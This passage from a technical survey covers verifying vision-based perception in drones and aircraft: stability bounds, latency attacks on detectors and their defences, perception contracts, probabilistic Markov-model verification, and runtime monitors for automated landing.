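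Convergence for every image also does not guarantee stability. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example in which the true value is always −1 or 1 and the measurement *y* lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A learned penalty of strength λ favours values far from zero. The best reconstruction is *y* + λ when *y* is zero or more, and *y* − λ when *y* is negative. An algorithm could find this reconstruction for every *y*, but the reconstruction still jumps by 2λ where *y* changes sign.

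A strongly convex penalty, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount ρ everywhere, rules out such jumps. If β is the largest factor by which the measurement process amplifies an image, a change of δ in the data moves the reconstruction by at most

βδ / (λρ).

This is *L*/(1 − *q*) again. For gradient descent on a smooth cost, with half the squared mismatch as the data term and a small enough step size *a*, *L* = *a*β and 1 − *q* = *a*λρ. The step size cancels in the ratio, as it did for the drone.

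Raising λ makes the reconstruction more stable but gives the penalty more influence over the result, which can reduce accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues show that this loss of accuracy is sometimes unavoidable. If a crack changes the true image by 1 unit but the measured data by only 0.01, a method that reproduces the crack accurately must amplify the change in the data a hundredfold. A method with a Lipschitz constant of 2 could change the reconstruction by at most 0.02, or 2% of the true change.

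### Inputs that lengthen the computation

An image can also change how long an algorithm runs, sometimes without changing its answer, and attackers have exploited this. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) targeted non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector compares overlapping candidate boxes and removes duplicates. Adding a single pattern to many different images created phantom objects that overloaded this step, while the detector still found the real ones. *Overload* (2023) examined the effect on small on-board computers.

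Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, collect measurements from many such studies:

| Component | What determines the work | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with box filtering | Number of candidate boxes | 15.2 ms rose to 41.4 ms |
| Object tracker | Number of objects remembered | 3.3 ms rose to 139.9 ms |
| Network that exits early when confident, split between a device and the cloud | Number of layers used | 0.5 ms rose to about 11 ms |
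| Network with an adaptive equation solver | Number of solver steps | Running time 335% higher |

These results come from different systems and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the components. Some attacks are also easy to notice. The one in the detector example kept only 18% of the original detections. A milder version that kept 64% of them took 24.0 ms, which is within the 33 ms between frames.

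An independent test described by Gu and colleagues raises further doubts about attacks on box filtering. Four published attacks failed to transfer to other versions or sizes of the same detector family. When a graphics processor did the filtering, the detector's limit on candidate boxes kept the delay below budgets of 100 to 500 ms. This result is less reassuring for a fast control loop, because those budgets are at least three times the interval between the drone's frames.

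Whether a slowdown causes a missed deadline depends on the rest of the system. If a stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time *t*, and the deadline is *D*, the attack must slow that stage by a factor of more than

1 + (*D*/*t* − 1) / *f*.

For a stage that takes a tenth of a 15 ms computation with a 33 ms deadline, the factor is 13.

A fixed cap removes the weakness only if it is applied before the heavy computation. One widely used detector limits the number of boxes it returns, but only after comparing all the candidates, so the limit protects the next stage and not the filtering. In the tracker, capping the objects admitted to each matching step cut the running time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 ms, and further measures reduced it to 6.3 ms, but accuracy under attack did not recover.

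Steps that always do the same amount of work need no cap. Some newer detectors evaluate a fixed number of possible objects and do no box filtering, and their running time stayed within 1% of normal under attack. The tracker that receives their output still slowed down, and in the strongest test the complete system took up to 13.5 times as long. Capping the number of detections passed to the tracker almost eliminated the slowdown from a weaker attack, but for one detector it also discarded 58% of the detections in ordinary images.

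Developers can also train a detector to resist these attacks. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) presents the first specialised defence for detectors on small devices. According to Gu and colleagues, it raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. Unlike a cap, this training does not guarantee an upper limit on the running time.

If an estimation loop runs a fixed number of constant-time steps, an attacker cannot slow it down, but it can still return an inadequate answer. For example, seven Newton steps starting from 19 m are inadequate at 105 pixels.

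## How much stability the whole system needs

Whether an inadequate estimate endangers the drone depends on how the controller uses it. Suppose the drone should hover at 10 m, and on every frame the controller corrects a fifth of the estimated deviation. One estimator reads 10 cm too high on every frame. It is stable, but the drone settles 10 cm too low. Another estimator alternates between reading 10 cm too high and 10 cm too low. Its output jumps by 20 cm between nearly identical images, yet the drone swings only about 1.1 cm to either side of 10 m, because each false correction largely cancels the one before.

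A stability guarantee is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe vehicle. Engineers need to know how much error and delay the controller can tolerate.

### From estimation error to deviation

Write *x*ₙ for the deviation from the intended course after *n* frames. Suppose the controller shrinks it by a factor *r* on each frame, and the estimation error adds at most *e*:

|*x*ₙ₊₁| ≤ *r*|*x*ₙ| + *e*.

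Applying this *N* times gives

|*x*_N| ≤ *r*ᴺ|*x*₀| + *e*(1 + *r* + … + *r*ᴺ⁻¹).

The first term shrinks toward zero and the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − *r*), so in the long run the deviation is at most *e*/(1 − *r*).

If the hovering drone corrects a share *k* of the estimated deviation, then *r* = 1 − *k*. An estimation error of up to *E* adds at most *e* = *kE*, so the bound is *kE*/*k* = *E*. With a smaller *k*, the drone reacts less to each false estimate but also removes less of the accumulated deviation, and the two effects cancel. Wind that pushes the drone by up to *w* per frame raises the bound to *E* + *w*/*k*, so a larger *k* reduces the effect of wind but not of a steady estimation error.

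Engineers can use this formula to work out how accurate the estimate must be. If the drone has to stay within 30 cm of its target height, *k* is 0.2 and the wind pushes it by up to 2 cm per frame, the wind accounts for 10 cm of the 30, so the estimate may be off by up to 20 cm.

The error often grows as the vehicle leaves its course. Suppose it is at most 10 cm plus half the deviation. For deviations of up to 2 m, a single limit would have to be 110 cm, and so would the bound on the drone's deviation. Putting the varying limit into the inequality gives

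|*x*ₙ₊₁| ≤ (1 − *k*/2)|*x*ₙ| + 10*k*,

and the long-run bound falls to 20 cm.

### When the estimate is late

An estimate that is *d* frames old does not account for the drone's movement since then. If the drone moves at most *v* per frame, the delay adds at most *dv* to the estimation error. With a two-frame delay and at most 3 cm of movement per frame, the error bound rises by 6 cm.

Delay can also make the drone swing further and further. Suppose the controller corrects 80% of the deviation, the estimates are exact but two frames old, and the drone has been 10 cm too high for three frames. Its next deviations are 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9 and 21.5 cm. With current estimates they would be 2, 0.4 and 0.08 cm. With a two-frame delay, the swings grow if *k* is above about 0.62. An engineer who has an iteration bound and a worst-case time per iteration can calculate the longest delay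 and choose a *k* small enough to keep the swings from growing.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract replaces the single limit *E* with a set *M*(*s*) of permitted estimates for each true state *s*. The magazine Nautilus explains the idea with a faulty speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver can still avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 mph below the speed limit.

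Mitra and colleagues divide the argument into conformance, which means that the real estimates always lie in *M*(*s*), and correctness, which means that the vehicle is safe with any estimates from *M*(*s*). A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Collect images from known positions and compare each estimate with the truth.
2. Fit a set *M*(*s*) that contains the estimates recorded near each state.
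3. In a model of the vehicle and its controller, replace the camera and the network with *M*.
4. Try to prove that the vehicle stays safe whichever permitted estimate the controller receives.
5. If the proof fails, exclude conditions that cause large errors, such as certain sun angles, and repeat.

The proof in step 4 involves no pixels, so engineers can use existing tools for ordinary control systems. Step 5 produces an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the vehicle may operate.

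The approach goes back to *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, in which Hsieh, Li and colleagues built such approximations from data, safety requirements and an analysis of the software that receives the estimates. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, by Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, developed the theory and a way to learn contracts from a finite set of images. They applied it to lane tracking and to a robot that drives between rows of crops.

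### A contract for automated landing

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lyapunov function *V*, which measures how far the vehicle is from its target region. The contract requires *V* to decrease at every state outside the target, for every estimate in *M*(*s*).

One dimension is enough to see what this allows. Let *x* be the distance off course and *V* = *x*²/2, and let the controller correct at a rate *k* times the estimated distance. Then *V* changes at the rate

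−*kx*(*x* + estimation error),

which is negative whenever the error is smaller than the distance itself. An aircraft that is 40 m off course can tolerate an error of 30 m, but at 3.6 m off course the error must be below 3.6 m.

Li and colleagues chose 3.6 m as the target for a simulated landing. The aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends along a 3-degree slope at 10 m/s. A neural network finds marked points on the runway, and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from them. Gyroscopes and similar sensors supply the orientation, so the contract covers only the three position coordinates.

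The algorithm fits the centre of *M*(*s*) by regression and then chooses a radius that covers a required share of the recorded estimates. To check correctness, it divides the states into small cells and uses linear bound propagation to find the fastest possible rise of *V* in each cell. If *V* might rise anywhere outside the target, the algorithm removes some conditions and fits a new contract.

| Source of the images | Light level | Other condition | Normal condition |
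|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo simulator | 0.2 to 1.2 | Sun angle, −0.1 to 0.6 | Light 1.0, sun angle 0 |
| Google Earth, Heathrow and O'Hare airports | 0.6 to 1.0 | Snow level, 0 to 0.4 | Light 1.0, no snow |

For both sources, the algorithm found a contract and a set of conditions under which it could show that the landing system is stable. The safe conditions formed irregular regions, so a simple rule such as "light above 0.6" would not describe them.

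The target is hard to meet. The runway system that Theau and Ducoffe attacked had a median position error of about 200 m on ordinary images, so it could not satisfy such a contract near touchdown.

The proof also guarantees only slow convergence. Li and colleagues require *V* to fall by at least 0.001 per second, and the approach lasts about 230 seconds, so the guaranteed total fall is 0.23. An aircraft that starts 10 m off course has *V* = 50, and at the guaranteed rate it would take about 12 hours to reach the required 6.48. The real fall is probably much faster, but the certificate is more useful for showing that an aircraft already within 3.6 m stays there. The proof also does not cover delay, because the controller in the model has a current estimate at every instant.

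### Conformance comes from data

The main weakness of perception contracts is that they compare the estimate with the true state. A network verifier cannot check this comparison, just as it cannot check the distance from the lane centre, so engineers have to measure conformance on samples.

Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the number of samples:

*n* = −ln δ / (2ε²),

where ε is the allowed gap between measured and true conformance, and δ is the probability that the gap is larger. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives about 34,500 samples. If 91% of them lie in the contract, at least 90% of future estimates should too, with 99.9% confidence. Strictly, the inequality requires a contract that was fixed before the samples were drawn, while the algorithm measures conformance on the samples it used for fitting. A second set of images would close this gap.

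More seriously, the stability proof holds only if every estimate conforms. At 90% conformance and 30 frames a second, three estimates per second can violate the contract. Scattered failures may do little harm, as with the estimator that alternated between too high and too low. But the 90% is an average over positions and conditions, so the failures could all occur in the last 200 m of the approach. The figure also applies only if future flights resemble the sampled ones.

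When the target has a known shape, engineers can replace some of this data with proof. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses a geometric model of the camera to design a landing estimator with certifiable error bounds. Such a bound can serve as a contract, but only for scenes that match the model.

### Markov models from measured error rates

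Another approach accepts that some estimates will be wrong and calculates how often the errors lead to an accident. A Markov model describes the vehicle as moving between a limited number of states with fixed probabilities. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built one for Boeing's experimental taxiing system. They ran its network on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one state with another. These are the results for the aircraft's heading:

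| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The dangerous entry is the 10.7% chance that the network reports left when the aircraft points right. If this happens on the centre line, the controller turns the aircraft further right, beyond the 35-degree limit in this coarse model. The network recognises the centre-line position 84.2% of the time, so the chance that it gets the position right but reports left is 0.842 × 0.107, or about 9% per step. For an aircraft that starts straight and on the centre line, the chance of exceeding the limit within two steps, summed over all paths, is about 1%. A probabilistic model checker does this calculation for longer sequences, and took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

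These numbers describe a simplified aircraft with three headings and five positions, and they treat errors in heading and position as independent. They also depend on error counts from a limited number of images. The network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but this shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the accident probabilities, but left out transitions they had never observed. Given two hours, this analysis could not go beyond a horizon of four steps.

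*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) represents each probability as a range, and the model checker assumes the worst value in it. The ranges allow for limited data and for differences within a state. Suppose a detector's success rate falls from 62% at 30 m to 38% at 40 m. A model that treats that stretch as one state would use about 50%, which is too optimistic for a car at 40 m. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate how fast the rate changes and widen the range to match.

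They tested this on automatic emergency braking in a driving simulator, using 181,000 images from 500 drives towards a parked car. In another 500 drives, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, the car crashed 330 times. The range of safety probabilities from their model contained the measured result at every state width they tried, while the range from an earlier method without confidence intervals never did. Their method is conservative, however, because wide states give wide ranges. Neighbouring frames from the same drive are also similar, so the 181,000 images carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

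### Checking the model in a new environment

Error rates measured in one environment may not hold in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine verification with a test of whether the model still applies. They first use training data to build a model with probability ranges and calculate the lowest chance of success it allows. They then collect runs with known true states in the new environment and work out which error rates those runs make plausible. The share of plausible rates that fall inside the model's ranges is the confidence that the model still applies.

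The result is a nested statement, such as "with 70% confidence, at least 69% of runs will succeed". The two percentages let a safety engineer see whether the weak point is the vehicle or the evidence.

In a synthetic task without a camera, an agent had to reach a point without hitting a barrier. The guaranteed chance of success was 69% from the furthest start and 84% from the nearest. The confidence was 65% to 78% in the unchanged environment, where every simulated run succeeded, and zero in ten altered environments. This separation is less impressive than it looks because even the mildest of the ten changes cut the success rate to about 50%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes because they could not say whether the model should still apply.

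The reported confidence is the median over all states, so it can be lower in up to half of them, including the dangerous ones. The median is used because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. The guarantee also depends on how finely the model divides space. Reducing the width of the states from 1.0 to 0.75 units raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 69.5% but lowered the confidence from 46% to 31%.

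Their other test did use images. A car has to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy pictures. The guaranteed chance of success was 99.9% from two reported starts, but in one of these the car started at top speed and only about four steps from the goal.

### Monitors that work during the flight

Validation before deployment cannot detect a fault that appears during a landing. A monitor can, but it has no access to the true position, so it has to check the available data for contradictions.

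*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. A network estimates where a runway's four corners appear in the image and the expected error of each estimate. A solver finds the pose that best fits these estimates, and the monitor calculates where the corners should appear from that pose. It divides each mismatch by its expected error, squares the results and adds them up. Four corners give eight coordinates and a pose has six unknowns, so two independent checks remain.

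When Valentin and colleagues moved the far end of the runway 184 m from its true place, the monitor's statistic clearly separated these cases from normal ones. They tested only this type of fault and used images already cropped around the runway. The last comparison in the printed pseudocode is reversed, so it would accept the bad cases, although the text describes the test correctly.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the expected errors. With two independent checks and 30 frames a second, a threshold of about 23 on the test statistic gives one false alarm an hour, if the errors are Gaussian and independent between frames. Valentin and colleagues found that their network's expected errors were about 20% too small. This multiplies the statistic by 1.44 and, at the same threshold, would produce a false alarm every 1.7 minutes. They suggest enlarging the expected errors.

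The monitor misses errors that are consistent with one another. Suppose the drone's pad has a third mark midway between the other two, so that at 10 m the gaps are 50 and 50 pixels. If the detector misplaces an outer mark and reports gaps of 50 and 20, the monitor raises an alarm, because evenly spaced marks seen from directly above have equal gaps at any height. If the detector reports 45 and 45, the gaps fit a height of 11.1 m, so the monitor raises no alarm.

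Păsăreanu and colleagues looked inside the network for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. Their guard rejects an image that shows such a pattern and takes another. It accepted 82% of the test images, and among these the rate of mistaking right for left fell from 10.7% to 4.8%. The system stops after a set number of rejections in a row. In their model, the chance of stopping with a limit of ten is about one in 30 million, but this treats the rejections as independent, and fog that spoils one image will probably spoil the next nine too.

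A contract can also help during operation if the software applies it in reverse. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a method that finds all the true states that could have produced the current estimate, then acts as if the riskiest one were true. If the drone's estimate can be off by up to 10% of the true height and reads 5 m, the true height is between 4.55 and 5.56 m, and the drone should descend as if it were at 4.55 m. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) learns such sets directly from data, so that each contains the true value with high probability. Neither method helps if an unfamiliar scene breaks the contract. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) addresses this problem with a controller that adapts to the network's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

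### Guidance from the aviation regulator

In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a concept paper on simpler machine-learning applications, which it calls level 1. In 2024, it issued one on levels 1 and 2. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that their accident probabilities could fill a gap in quantitative evaluation for future certification. Developers and regulators could compare the probabilities with a required level of safety.

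Valentin and colleagues cite the 2024 paper on the need to keep monitoring a system after deployment. They say their methods address only a fraction of the overall requirements. Full compliance would also require them to show that the expected errors and the monitor remain reliable across many operating conditions, including real flights.

They also list real-time onboard operation as a requirement for a landing system. Their networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop, a measured rate rather than a proven limit. The pose solver that follows is iterative, and Valentin and colleagues note that the problem becomes sensitive to small image errors at low altitude. To show that the position arrives on time, a developer would also need an iteration bound for the solver and a worst-case execution time on the aircraft's own computer.
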